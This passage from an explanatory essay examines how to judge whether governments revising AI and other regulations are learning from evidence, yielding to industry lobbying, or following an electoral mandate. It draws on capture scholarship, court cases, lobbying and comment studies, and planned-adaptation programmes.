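# How to tell whether a regulator is learning or yielding to industry when it revises AI rules

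## Why a weakened rule can mean either learning or lobbying

Governments often change rules after adopting them, by postponing a deadline, exempting some firms, dropping a requirement or repealing the rule. Sometimes officials do this because they have found a fault in the rule while applying it, and sometimes because the firms it regulates have lobbied for the change. Scholars have argued for half a century about how to tell these two causes apart, mostly in the regulation of railways, airlines, drugs and banks, and they are now having the same argument about AI rules.

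Suppose a country passes a law requiring any employer that uses AI software to rank job applicants to first hire an outside auditor to test the software for bias. Five months before the law takes effect, the government postpones it by two years, explaining that there is no agreed method for such an audit and that only four firms in the country offer one. Both claims are true. But the software vendors' trade association also met officials nine times that spring and asked for a two-year delay, and since the law passed, a party promising lighter rules for business has won an election. The officials may have learned something, yielded to the industry, or done what voters chose, and the text of the postponement would be the same in all three cases.

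An *adaptive revision* is a change that officials make because evidence gathered since a rule's adoption showed that it worked differently than they had expected. A *change of mandate* is a revision that follows from an election or a new government's priorities, with or without new evidence or lobbying. *Regulatory capture* is a pattern in which an industry, through deliberate action, repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. A single postponement can therefore be an instance of yielding to industry, but it cannot establish capture. These explanations can overlap, since the vendors may have lobbied by telling the government, correctly, that there were no auditors.

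### How governments make and change rules

In the United States, Congress passes a statute and often leaves the detail to an agency. The Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026) describes the usual process, called *notice and comment*. The agency publishes a draft rule, takes written comments, typically for at least 30 days, and then issues a final rule with a statement of its basis and its responses to the comments. It must normally repeat these steps to amend or repeal a rule. A White House office reviews the more significant rules for the quality of the cost-benefit analysis and for consistency with the President's policy preferences, so elected politics is part of the process by design. People harmed by a rule can sue, and a court may strike it down if the agency acted arbitrarily. Agencies can skip notice and comment for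 guidance documents and when the full procedure would be impracticable. These requirements don't bind a legislature, which changes a statute by passing another one and doesn't have to explain the change as an agency would.

The European Commission drafts European Union legislation. The elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of member states' ministers, amend the draft and must agree on one text. Changes to existing laws follow the same process. Before proposing anything major, the Commission usually consults the public and prepares an *impact assessment*, a study of the problem, the options and their costs and benefits. The Commission's own Better Regulation Guidelines set out these steps and also cover the evaluation of existing laws.

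### Stigler's inference

The modern argument about capture starts in 1971, when the Chicago economist George Stigler wrote in *The theory of economic regulation* that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly to that industry's advantage. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, but readers have attached the idea to him ever since. Stigler argued that an industry that wins a subsidy has to share it with every newcomer the subsidy attracts, so a law that keeps newcomers out is worth more. He therefore expected every industry with enough political power to seek control over entry. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated American airlines and had not let in one new major carrier since its creation in 1938.

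Stigler also ran a small statistical test, comparing the truck weight limits of all 48 American states in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking freight from the railways. The limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks, where roads were better, and where the average rail haul was long, which meant that trucks threatened the railways less. Stigler had included road quality because the public would worry about heavy trucks breaking up poor surfaces, so his results are consistent with a public-interest reason for the limits as well as industrial ones. For four-wheeled trucks, the three factors together accounted for about half of the variation in limits between states.

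Stigler later turned this kind of finding into a method. He argued in 1975 that a policy's announced goals may have little to do with what it does, and that "the truly intended effects should be deduced from the actual effects." Someone using this method infers a rule's purpose from who gains. In the invented audit law, the vendors gained two more years of sales without outside audits of their software, so that person would immediately conclude that the government meant them to.

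The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss quote that passage in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014) to reject it. They object that the method will almost always find a winner, because any rule or change to a rule moves money from some people to others. They cite the economist Roger Noll, who had warned that a search for winners is "virtually certain to succeed." An industry may gain through officials' mistakes, agency drift or coincidence, or as a by-product of a rule that serves everybody. Carpenter's chapter in the book, *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, adds that a decision may match an industry's wishes because of ordinary representation, or because the industry and the public want the same thing.

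A case from 1927 shows how wrong it can be to infer capture from who benefits. The Federal Radio Commission refused that year to widen the band of frequencies open to broadcasting. Existing stations stood to gain from the scarcity, and the refusal became a classic example of capture. Moss and Jonathan Decker later re-examined the historical record, and *Conclusion*, the closing chapter of Moss and Carpenter's book, describes the evidence for capture as "essentially zero." Manufacturers feared that a wider band would make existing radios obsolete, and engineers feared interference. Broadcasters were divided, and some were the strongest supporters of expansion, as the political scientist Philip Wallach notes in *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, his review of the book.

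### What a claim of capture has to show

Carpenter and Moss's definition is the one given above, with the addition that the diversion can lie either in the text of a law or in the way officials apply it. Anyone who alleges capture should, on their account, show three things:

1. A defeasible model of the public interest, that is, an account of what would serve the public that other people could show to be false.
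2. A shift in policy away from the public interest, so described, and toward the interest of the industry.
3. Action and intent by the industry in pursuit of that shift, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

The first requirement is the hardest to meet. Carpenter and Moss ask the accuser to state and defend a definition of the public interest, but they decline to say whether it should rest on repeated majority votes or welfare economics. The legal scholar David Engstrom explains the difficulty in *Corralling Capture*. Showing that an industry changed a policy requires knowing what the policy would otherwise have been, and almost any policy can be framed as serving the public. In an essay for the online magazine ProMarket, Carpenter proposes using as a benchmark the intent of statutes that Congress has passed, the President has signed and, if they were challenged,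 the courts have upheld. That works well enough when an agency waters down a statute, but badly when a legislature rewrites its own law, because the benchmark changes with the revision. Judging such a revision requires a fixed point outside the new text, such as the purpose the legislature originally gave or an estimate of costs and benefits.

Accusers most often skip the third requirement. Carpenter and Moss give the example of an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney wrote that the railways could use the commission and that it would come round to their view as it aged. The letter shows only that one interested observer predicted capture, though scholars have quoted it ever since as proof that capture happened. A lobbyist's boast about a rule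 that helped his client deserves the same caution.

Capture also comes in degrees. *Weak capture* reduces a rule's net benefit but leaves it positive; *strong capture* leaves the public worse off than it would be with no regulation. Moss and Carpenter express the net benefit as B − K − C, where B is the rule's benefits, K its costs, and C the loss that capture causes. Suppose a rule has benefits of 100 and costs of 60. If capture causes a loss of 15, the net benefit falls from 40 to 25, and the rule is still worth having. If the loss is 50, the net benefit is −10, and the public would be better off without the rule. Because the test is the public's net benefit rather than the extent of industry's influence, an agency that thought only of its industry could still count as weakly captured. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare, while most and perhaps all regulatory systems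 suffer from some undue influence.

Stigler had in mind firms that acquire rules. Carpenter and Moss add *corrosive capture*, in which organised firms weaken or remove rules, making regulation less strict, or cheaper for themselves, than lawmakers intended or than would serve the public interest. They think this kind is probably now more common, since so much modern regulation protects health, safety and the environment and costs firms money without shielding them from rivals. Deregulation therefore wouldn't cure it. Where strong capture is also corrosive, they suggest replacing the whole regime with one that actually constrains firms.

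Companies still lobby for rules that burden their competitors. In the 2000s the cigarette maker Philip Morris lobbied for regulation by the Food and Drug Administration, and Wallach finds it easy to believe that the company wanted to make it harder for upstarts to compete. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson 2026) makes the same argument about AI: large technology firms promote their own internal practices as the standard for everyone, knowing that smaller competitors will find it hard to comply. The paper relies on Stigler's sentence for the general claim, and that sentence does not establish it, but the mechanism is plausible and could be checked case by case. Because rules can shield established firms from competition, loosening them can serve the public. When American regulators and Congress dismantled the controls on airline entry and trucking in the 1970s and early 1980s, fares and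 freight rates fell, and Wallach reports a consensus that the public gained.

### Is the standard too strict?

Wallach calls the definition "exceptionally demanding" and notes that the people who proposed it nearly concede this. They write in a footnote that the Civil Aeronautics Board is the American case that comes closest to meeting all three requirements, but that even there proof of the industry's part "remains elusive." If even the best case in a century fails the standard, the standard may not be of much use.

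They answer that setting a high bar may lead them to miss some real capture, but that over-diagnosis is "far more common" at present. Some evidence supports this. In *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application*, Yackee (2022) asked interest groups about 41 Food and Drug Administration rules and guidance documents. Groups that had failed to get what they wanted were more likely to call the process captured, even when she gave them all the same definition. In The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture*, the legal scholar Cary Coglianese observes that the left tends to see capture in lax rules and the right in strict ones.

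The reply is good guidance for scholars deciding what to publish. It helps less when deciding about a particular rule, because failing to prove capture does not prove that officials learned anything. "We have gained experience with the rule" is also a causal claim, and governments make it at least as casually as their critics allege capture. Anyone who calls a revision adaptive should be able to name the evidence, show that it arrived after the rule was adopted, and explain why it justified this change rather than another.

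Officials can also sincerely believe they have learned when they have only absorbed an industry's outlook. The legal scholar James Kwak calls this *cultural capture*. Carpenter and Moss apply the same three requirements to it as to any other kind of capture. Engstrom doubts that one can distinguish it from the ordinary competition of ideas, in which some arguments win. He is probably right about any single decision, but over a series of decisions one can at least check whether anyone outside the industry ever won.

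### When voters change the government

A 1983 US Supreme Court case combined new evidence, industry hardship and an election. In 1977 the federal car-safety agency ordered manufacturers to fit either airbags or automatic seatbelts, starting with large cars in the 1982 model year. In July 1980 it estimated that the devices would save 9,000 more lives a year once every car had them. Ronald Reagan won the presidency that autumn. In February 1981 the new Secretary of Transportation reopened the rule, citing the car industry's difficulties. The agency delayed the rule by a year, then rescinded it before it took effect.

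The agency did have new information. It had expected airbags in 60% of new cars, but learned that manufacturers planned to put automatic belts in about 99% of them. Most of those belts would detach easily, and the agency feared that drivers would detach them and leave them that way. Justice Byron White (1983), in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc. v. State Farm*, accepted that agencies may adapt their rules to changing circumstances, but saw no reason to presume that such changes call for less regulation rather than more. An agency that rescinds a rule must give "a reasoned analysis" for the reversal. Here the problem with the belts justified, at most, an amendment that no longer allowed detachable belts as a way to comply. It gave no reason to doubt airbags, and all nine justices faulted the agency for rescinding the rule without discussing whether to require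 airbags alone.

The justices disagreed about the belts, and Justice William Rehnquist's partial dissent in the same Supreme Court decision gave the third explanation its classic statement. He connected the agency's changed view with the election of a President from the other party. He called a change of administration by popular vote "a perfectly reasonable basis" for an agency to reappraise the costs and benefits of its rules, as long as it stays within the limits set by Congress. According to McKarcher (2008), the Court had never fully endorsed this formulation as of 2008. But the majority also accepted that an agency's view of the public interest may change even when circumstances don't, provided only that the agency gives reasons.

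Carpenter and Moss also concede that deregulation with the sanction of voters is less likely to meet their definition than deregulation a regulator starts alone. Two studies in their book support this. Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer found that political appointees measurably changed how the federal mine-safety agency acted, beyond the influence of the mining industry. Christopher Carrigan studied the Minerals Management Service, the offshore-drilling regulator that many people blamed after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010. Some of its officials had taken bribes and lavish gifts from firms they oversaw, but Carrigan traces its preference for energy production over caution largely to voters and legislators, who had wanted more drilling, so the policy might well have been the same without the corruption.

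A mandate is easy to claim after the fact, though. Few elections are decided by one technical rule, and an industry can lobby a party before the vote as well as an agency after it. The explanation is more plausible if the winners promised this kind of change in advance and now defend it as their own choice, and less plausible if they call it a technical correction. Even a clear mandate would only show that the winners had the right to make the decision, which could still be a bad one.

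### Six questions to put to a revision

Carpenter and Moss wrote their standard for claims about an industry's repeated influence, and the *State Farm* test binds only agencies. Judging a single revision, often one made by a legislature, requires a more modest standard. The six questions below are a working tool drawn from this literature, not an established test, and no single answer settles a case.

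To show that they revised a rule because they learned something, officials need to identify a fact they lacked when they wrote it. A rule that nobody has applied cannot yield evidence about its effects, though preparing to comply can expose a fault, as the carmakers' plans did. It also matters who produced the fact. The agency originally approved only belts that could not be detached, then accepted detachable ones at a manufacturer's request. The industry chose detachable belts almost everywhere, and that choice became the reason for repeal.

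Another test is whether officials published the evidence and the alternatives early enough for people to use them. Even an accurate record can't help anyone change the outcome if it comes out too late. In *State Farm*, the Court refused to consider arguments against airbags that the industry's lawyers supplied later, because the agency had not given them itself. In November 2025 the EU's ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, found shortcomings in three fast-track proposals on corporate sustainability, farm policy and migrant smuggling, according to the European Ombudsman's *Urgent decision-making procedures need further monitoring, says Ombudswoman*. The European Commission had called the proposals urgent and left out impact assessments and public consultations. It replied that it had followed its guidelines for urgent cases and had set out the evidence in staff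 working documents, one published with its proposal and two published later. The ombudsman suggested publishing such documents early enough for a public debate before adoption.

A change fits the documented fault if it repairs that fault and does no more. In the invented case, the lack of an audit method supports a delay until a method exists. It does not support a permanent exemption for small employers, or the repeal of a separate duty to tell applicants that software has ranked them. A change that goes too far need not come from lobbying, since a new government may want less regulation. But the fault then explains only part of the change, and the government has to defend the rest on other grounds.

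One test is whom officials heard and whether they heard them in public. Contact with industry is weak evidence of yielding by itself. Regulators of complex products need information that only the firms have, and Nolan McCarty, another contributor to Carpenter and Moss's book, shows with a formal model that this need may tilt decisions toward industry even when officials pursue the public interest. Coglianese adds that influence, unlike lobbying, can't be observed, because it is the difference between what officials did and what they would have done without the lobbying. Statistical studies of comments and final rules try to estimate that difference. Without such a study, one can still ask whether officials also heard the people the rule protects, and whether they published the industry's factual claims so that others could dispute them. Engstrom thinks notice and comment is better insulated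 from industry influence than enforcement decisions, which agencies often make out of public view. Those decisions can weaken a rule without changing its text.

*Does the same process ever tighten rules?* Officials who revise rules in light of evidence should sometimes find that a rule is too weak. Corrosive capture would produce a long run of revisions that all favour the regulated firms, but so would a government elected to deregulate, or a first set of rules that legislators had deliberately made too strict. An occasional tightening doesn't rule out capture either, if the stricter rule suits the largest firms.

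*Does the change keep the data that would show it was a mistake?* Carpenter and Moss want an accuser's model of the public interest to be refutable, and it seems fair to ask the same of a government's claim that it has learned. If the government postpones the audits but still makes employers record how the software ranked applicants, researchers could find out in two years whether the delay let biased software through. If it also drops the records, its claim that the delay did no harm becomes very hard to test, whether or not the vendors influenced the change.

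## What lobbying records, comments and matching text can prove

People who accuse a government of yielding to an industry usually cite public records of what firms spent on lobbying, whom they met, which officials they hired, what they wrote to the agency, and which of their sentences ended up in the rule. Most of this evidence would look much the same if officials had revised the rule because they had learned something.

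### Weighing evidence with a likelihood ratio

A *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly evidence favours one explanation over another. It is the probability of finding the evidence if the first explanation is true, divided by the probability of finding it if the second is true. A ratio of 1 means the evidence favours neither. Multiplying the odds held before seeing the evidence by the ratio gives the updated odds.

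An observer of the postponed audit law might start with even odds between two explanations, that officials yielded to the vendors or that they learned something. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that text matching an industry paper turns up in 90% of revisions where officials yielded. It also turns up in 60% of revisions where they learned, because firms often describe real faults accurately and officials borrow their wording. Finding matching text therefore moves the odds that officials yielded from even to 90/60, or 1.5 to 1, which is a probability of 60%. Suppose also that a required impact assessment is missing in 70% of revisions where officials yielded and 20% of those where they learned.

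| Finding (invented numbers) | If officials yielded | If officials learned | Ratio | Even odds become |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text matches an industry paper | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 60% |
| No text matches | 10% | 40% | 0.25 | 20% |
| Impact assessment missing | 70% | 20% | 3.5 | 78% |
| Match and missing assessment, if independent | 63% | 12% | 5.25 | 84% |

With these numbers, failing to find a match would change the observer's estimate more than finding one would. When evidence nearly always accompanies yielding but often accompanies learning too, its absence is a stronger sign that officials didn't yield than its presence is that they did.

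The last row holds only if the two findings are independent, meaning that within each group of revisions a match makes a missing assessment neither more nor less likely. Often they aren't, because one cause produces both. An office with three weeks to draft an amendment has no time for an assessment and little time to write its own text, so it borrows some, and it would do the same in a real emergency. Suppose that 90% of revisions without an assessment contain borrowed text, whether or not they are honest. Then, once an observer knows that the assessment is missing, finding a match adds no information, and the probability stays at 78%.

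Someone who initially put the chance of yielding at 20% would also reach only 57% with both findings, even if they were independent. The ratio compares only two explanations. If a newly elected government skips the assessment in 60% of its revisions because it promised voters quick action, the missing assessment favours yielding over a change of mandate by a ratio of only 70/60, or about 1.2.

Nobody judging a real revision will have percentages like these. But an accuser who uses the method has to ask how often the same evidence would turn up if the officials had done nothing wrong, a question accusers tend to skip.

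### Money, meetings and jobs

Lobbying expenditure is the easiest of these records to find and probably the weakest evidence. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) cites a count in which the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120% in 2023, with industry hiring 85% of them. Firms hire lobbyists when they think regulation is coming, so one would expect this rise whether or not anyone in government gave way. Industry's larger share also has a structural cause. Most rules spread their benefits across society and concentrate their costs on particular industries, so the businesses that pay have more reason to take part (Yackee, 2019, *The Politics of Rulemaking in the United States*). Spending shows that firms cared about a decision and could afford to pursue it, but not what they asked for or whether they got it.

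Records of meetings are more specific, because they show which firm met which official, and when. In the United States, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the White House office that reviews significant rules, meets outside groups during its reviews. *New Research Affirms that Corporate Interest Lobbying at OIRA Holds Sway*, from an advocacy group called the Center for Progressive Reform, reports that rules discussed at such meetings were 29% more likely to change than other rules. But groups ask for meetings about the rules they dispute most, and those might well have changed more often anyway.

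It also matters how "change" is measured. In *Influence and the Administrative Process*, Haeder and Yackee (2015) criticize earlier work on this kind of lobbying for relying on the White House's own yes-or-no record of whether a rule had changed, which counts even a trivial change in punctuation. They instead compared the text that agencies sent for review with the text that came out. Rules that drew more lobbying changed more, and the changes were larger when business dominated the lobbying. In a later study, they found that an average of 18% of the content of rules that had attracted lobbying changed during final review.

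This is better evidence of influence, but it can't distinguish yielding to industry from a change of mandate, because the office works on the president's behalf. A firm may have persuaded the reviewers, or it may have asked for something the president already wanted. Yackee cites an earlier study that concluded that when presidential politics and cost-benefit considerations conflict in these reviews, politics almost always prevails.

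Lobbyists and regulators also talk before an agency publishes a draft, often off the public record. Yackee's survey of people who took part early in transportation rulemaking suggested that these conversations help put some subjects on the agency's agenda and keep others off it. If a lobbyist talks an agency out of proposing a rule at all, there is no draft to compare with the lobbyist's requests. A thin record of meetings is therefore poor evidence that nobody influenced the agency.

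Staff who move between industry and agency, through what critics call the *revolving door*, carry knowledge and contacts with them. Yackee describes a network study of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. Organisations with more employment ties to the SEC were more likely to send it comments, but this doesn't show that they were more likely to get the rules they wanted. An official who hopes for a job in the industry might go easy on a future employer, or might write demanding rules to show off expertise that firms will pay for. A career move is stronger evidence of industry influence if the person worked on the rule in question and decided differently from colleagues with no such ties.

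### What comments change

Comments are the best-studied evidence, because American agencies publish the proposed rule, the comments on it and the final rule. In *A Bias Towards Business?*, Yackee and Yackee (2006) tested whether federal agencies favour business during notice and comment, using more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. They found that only business commenters influenced the content of final rules, and that this influence grew as business's share of the comments rose. Earlier studies had found little sign of such a bias.

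A pattern across 30 rules is stronger evidence than an anecdote about one, but it doesn't show why the agencies changed the rules. Businesses often bring specialised knowledge to their comments, so the agencies may have learned from them. Yackee, who co-wrote the study, accepts that most research of this kind is observational, which makes it hard to draw definite conclusions about causes. *Reconsidering Agency Capture During Regulatory Policymaking* (Yackee, 2014) defines capture as control of an agency's decisions by an outside group, and treats influence as necessary but not sufficient for it. Yackee applied that distinction to 36 transportation rules and found that business took part heavily and seemed to influence some of them, but didn't dominate. She thinks that comments from state and local officials may have helped prevent this by giving the agency other sources of information.

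Researchers sometimes count how often an agency mentions a group's comments when it explains the final rule. Alexander Love's *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026), a study of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023, gives a reason to distrust that count. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) reports that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change in the binding text. Agencies often cited comments that they went on to reject, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that they do this to build a record they can defend in court while keeping their freedom to decide.

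*Comments that Count* (2026), a study of SEC rules on corporate governance, found that the SEC was more likely to cite letters from listed companies in its final rules and to make material changes that matched their positions. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Corporate Lobbying Can Undermine Governance Rulemaking* (2025) reports that, in an earlier version of the study, company letters received 70% more citations than letters from academics and 0.34 more net changes in their favour, about 72% of a standard deviation. Love's finding is a reason to discount the citations, but the changes are harder to dismiss. The companies that wrote also tended to be ones where managers faced little supervision, for example because one person was both chief executive and chairman. That suggests managers were protecting themselves rather than their shareholders, and few studies of comments come so close to showing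 a private motive. The SEC could still have made the changes because it thought the managers were right.

Some requests are also much easier to grant than others. The Mercatus Center's *When Will They Listen?* found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues that commenters raised about economically important rules. Requests to clarify wording succeeded more than half the time, significantly more often than requests to change the substance. A lobbyist with many successes may therefore have won mostly clarifications.

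Agencies also revise many provisions that no commenter mentions. In *Who Gets Heeded?*, Fan and Yao (2026) split 36 rulemakings by the US Environmental Protection Agency into separate duties, such as a deadline or a reporting requirement, and matched 70,075 comments to the duties they addressed. The agency revised 69% of the duties that at least five commenters had addressed, and 51.5% of the rest. When duties were compared within the same rulemaking, the difference was too uncertain to establish an effect. Most of the revisions were to duties that no commenter had mentioned, and the agency revised duties that drew opposition about as often as duties that drew support.

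These results don't refute Yackee and Yackee, who studied other rules and asked about business in particular. They indicate how often an agency rewrites provisions with little or no prompting, which is something like the denominator of a likelihood ratio for industry influence. If that happens to about half of an agency's provisions, a firm's getting a rewrite it asked for is very weak evidence of its power, at least until someone compares the request with what the agency wrote.

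### Text that matches a lobby paper

Comparing the texts can show where wording came from. If an unusual phrase appears first in a trade association's paper and then in the government's amendment, somebody probably passed it along, and officials who deny having seen the paper need to explain the match. The dates are essential because lobbyists also quote leaked drafts to the officials who wrote them. A search for a common source is essential too, since both sides may have copied an older statute or a technical standard.

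Matching text can show where wording came from, but not why officials adopted it. An official who agrees that a definition is unworkable may take the industry's replacement because it is well drafted. The match is stronger evidence of yielding if officials adopted the wording against their own staff's advice, or if they also copied a factual error that an independent check would have caught.

Software makes these comparisons fast, but it measures similarity of wording, not of legal effect. Replacing "must" with "may" barely changes the wording of a long paragraph but turns a duty into an option. Fan and Yao used a similarity score to sort revisions into editorial and substantive ones, but when they read the texts without seeing the scores, they found that the score could not reliably tell the two apart.

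Showing only the successful requests can mislead even more. Suppose that a trade association made 40 requests and the government adopted 10 of them. A table of those 10 beside the matching articles would look damning. The full list would show that the government refused the other 30, though the 10 it adopted could have been the ones that mattered. An article-by-article comparison, like those between EU proposals and lobby papers, should include the requests that failed, and what the industry's opponents asked for and got.

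### Information capture and the AI dockets

Some kinds of influence would leave no sign of a problem in these records. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner uses the term *information capture* for cases in which regulated firms gain control over decisions through the volume and technical complexity of the information they submit. Each study or data set in the file may be proper, but the agency has to deal with all of it. So does anyone who wants to respond, and a small charity may be unable to afford the work. Yackee cites research on financial rules which found that fewer kinds of participants took part as the rules became more technical. In an extreme case, the file would hold a mass of expert evidence and no serious objections, and would look the same as the file on a careful revision that nobody disputed.

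Tran and colleagues looked for signs of this in American AI policy. They collected 40 dockets (files of comments on a proposed rule or a request for information) from ten federal agencies. They removed mass-campaign copies, supplementary files and comments shorter than two pages, which left 2,664 of 13,698 comments. They then used a language model to extract the sources each commenter cited.

Comments from universities, civil society groups and government bodies contained between 2.1 and 2.4 times as many citations as business comments of the same length. University comments cited research articles about eight times as often as business comments did, while businesses mostly cited websites. Both businesses and civil society organisations cited their own work. Just 38 commenters accounted for 55% of all self-citations, including 13 civil society organisations and 10 businesses.

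Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that comments alone are a means of information capture. That conclusion is fair for citations, but citations are an imperfect measure of what worried Wagner. A company that submits its own unpublished test results may cite nothing. Comparing comments of equal length also removes differences in volume, which is half of the concept of information capture. And the study counted trade associations separately from firms, although a firm can leave the citations to the association that usually speaks for it. Associations cited about 1.7 times as much as businesses, with an emphasis on legal and government sources.

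The study doesn't measure whether the comments influenced outcomes. Many of the dockets had not led to a regulation, so Tran and colleagues had no final text to compare with the comments. Regulators may have ignored the well-documented university submissions and followed the thinly documented corporate ones, or the reverse.

### Cultural capture and what insiders report

Kwak's *cultural capture*, in which officials absorb an industry's outlook, is harder still to find in a docket. It works through shared identity, social networks and the status that officials grant to people they admire, so nobody has to request anything. If the official who drafts a rule already thinks as the industry does, the draft will suit the industry from the start, and a study that measures how far the rule moves between draft and final version will find no movement.

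In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts from government, research and civil society, most of them in the United States. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. Agenda-setting came up as a channel of industry influence in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence through academic research in ten, information management in nine, and cultural capture through status in seven. Most interviewees worried that industry influence would produce weak rules or none (corrosive capture) rather than rules that shut out competitors. But most did not think that industry had already captured American AI policy.

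Those interviews record what informed people thought before most of the AI rules discussed here existed. The interviewer had also shown each expert a table of possible channels, so the counts reflect which channels people recognised on a list, not how often firms used each one or whether it worked. The experts also did not agree on what AI regulation should achieve. They named 14 goals, and only preventing harm came up in more than half of the interviews. Anyone applying Carpenter and Moss's three-part standard to AI has to deal with that disagreement first.

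A later paper, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), makes a stronger accusation. It lists 27 patterns of corporate capture and reports 249 cases of them in 100 news articles published around four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. One of the two most common kinds was "narrative capture", chiefly the argument that regulation stifles innovation or is red tape.

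This is a useful catalogue of tactics, and it covers the years that Wei and colleagues could not. But it has a serious weakness as proof of capture. A company that publicly argues that a rule would slow innovation is lobbying, but its argument may be right, so counting it as a case of capture assumes what the accuser has to prove. News reports also favour conflict, and the count isn't compared with the times when industry pushed just as hard and lost. The 249 cases show that journalists often described such behaviour, but not how much of it changed a rule.

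### Evidence-based policy as care or as delay

Much of the lobbying over AI rules is about the role of evidence. Companies and some researchers ask governments to make "evidence-based" policy, which critics interpret as a request to delay regulation.

The argument for demanding evidence is that a rule written on a guess may burden firms without reducing any harm, or may fix in law a test that soon becomes useless. American governments of both parties have endorsed the principle. Tran and colleagues note that the Biden administration told agencies in a 2021 memorandum to base decisions on the best available science and data. The Trump administration withdrew that memorandum and then, in 2025, ordered agencies to rely on science that is reproducible and transparent. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, writing in *Science* in 2025, also want scientific understanding to inform AI policy and policy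 to speed up the production of evidence.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) agree that evidence is irreplaceable, but they object to setting the standard of evidence so high that governments systematically neglect some risks. They cite the debates over tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985, when calls for evidence-based policy served to play down the urgency of the problem, delay regulation and protect the industry. They propose making the search for evidence the first aim of regulation, and list 15 goals that would help governments identify and study AI risks.

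The tobacco comparison shows that an industry can use this language to stall, but not that a given AI company is doing so, since someone with an honest doubt would use the same words. Tran and colleagues see a conflict between the industry's calls for evidence and how little evidence its own comments cite, and suggest that the calls may be a delaying tactic. That inference seems hasty, because a firm can cite little itself and still consistently hold that whoever proposes a rule should prove the need for it.

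Both camps want governments to gather more evidence, but they disagree about what to do in the meantime and who should have to produce the evidence when firms hold most of it. If a company opposes a safety rule because nobody has documented enough accidents, and also opposes a duty to report accidents, it is helping to block the evidence it asks for. Its demand for evidence is much more credible if it supports the reporting duty and says in advance what findings would change its mind.

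## Air-quality reviews, expiry dates and other built-in revision

Lawmakers can partly avoid this dispute by deciding in advance when they will reopen a rule and who will gather evidence in the meantime. A fixed schedule ought to make learning easier to recognise, because the review takes place whether or not anybody has lobbied for it, and outsiders can compare what officials did with what they had committed to do. But governments have often failed to keep such schedules, and even in the best American example people still argue about why officials decided as they did.

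### Planned adaptation

McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, use the term *planned adaptation* for a programme in which the government has both committed in advance to reconsider an existing policy from scratch and made a systematic effort to have new facts ready when it does.

McCray and colleagues looked for American examples, mostly in federal environmental, health and safety regulation. They started from a report on a 90-day review of existing rules that President George H. W. Bush had ordered in 1992, asked administrative lawyers and agency staff for more cases, and added several government-wide initiatives, for a total of 32. They excluded more than half, either because the example had changed nothing substantial or because they couldn't confirm that anyone had carried it out. Six of the excluded examples were promises to review an agency's rules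 every two, three or five years, and they couldn't confirm that any of these had led to a review.

Some of the remaining cases showed "changing without learning": officials altered or dropped rules without a concerted attempt to find out what those rules had done. Others showed learning without change. The federal car-safety agency, whose airbag rule reached the Supreme Court in *State Farm*, had published a series of studies of its past rules, but its staff knew of no case in which it had used a study to adjust a rule.

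Five programmes remained, covering air pollutants, air safety, prescription drugs, and nutrition standards for people and for animals. The search was informal, so five out of 32 is not an estimate of how often American agencies learn. The result is still a reason to be suspicious when a government describes a revision as part of a regular review. Presidents of both parties had been ordering agencies to re-examine old rules since 1978, but only the 1992 effort produced a public account of its results.

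In all five programmes, one body assesses the evidence and another decides whether to change the rule. For example, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates air crashes, while the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. Congress made the board independent in 1975, after cargo doors failed in flight on some DC-10 airliners and critics accused the manufacturer, the aviation agency and the White House of resisting the board's recommendations. The separation also lets outsiders compare the investigators' findings with the regulator's decision. By the time of the survey, authorities had carried out more than 80% of the board's more than 10,000 recommendations, and anyone looking for signs of industry influence could start with those not carried out.

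Agencies rarely ask for such arrangements, and in most of these cases Congress or other outsiders imposed them. Some officials told McCray and colleagues that they lacked the resources to re-examine old rules. A rule that may soon change is also harder to enforce. The economist Lori Bennear and the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener, who call the approach *adaptive regulation*, count this uncertainty among its drawbacks, since a company that doesn't know what the limit will be in ten years may put off buying the equipment to meet it. Another drawback they identify is repeated lobbying, because every review gives interest groups another chance to press for what they want.

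More rounds of lobbying need not mean more influence in total. If a rule costs an industry $10 million a year and the discount rate is 5%, getting rid of it permanently is worth $200 million to the industry. If the government will reconsider the rule in five years anyway, a victory now is secure only until then and is worth about $43 million. The industry should therefore spend less on each round, though it has to fight more of them. But each round also has fixed costs for staff time and expert reports, which a trade association can pay every five years but a small charity can perhaps pay only once. McCray and colleagues speculate that public-interest groups may avoid regular reviews for this reason.

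### How the United States reviews its limit on fine particles

McCray and colleagues consider the federal programme for air-quality standards the most fully developed example of planned adaptation. The pollutants it covers include *fine particulate matter*, or PM2.5, airborne particles no more than 2.5 micrometres across. Particle pollution contributes to heart attacks and aggravates asthma. McCray and colleagues cite estimates that clean-air rules accounted for about three-quarters of the measured benefits of all federal regulation, and that about 90% of that share came from controlling particles.

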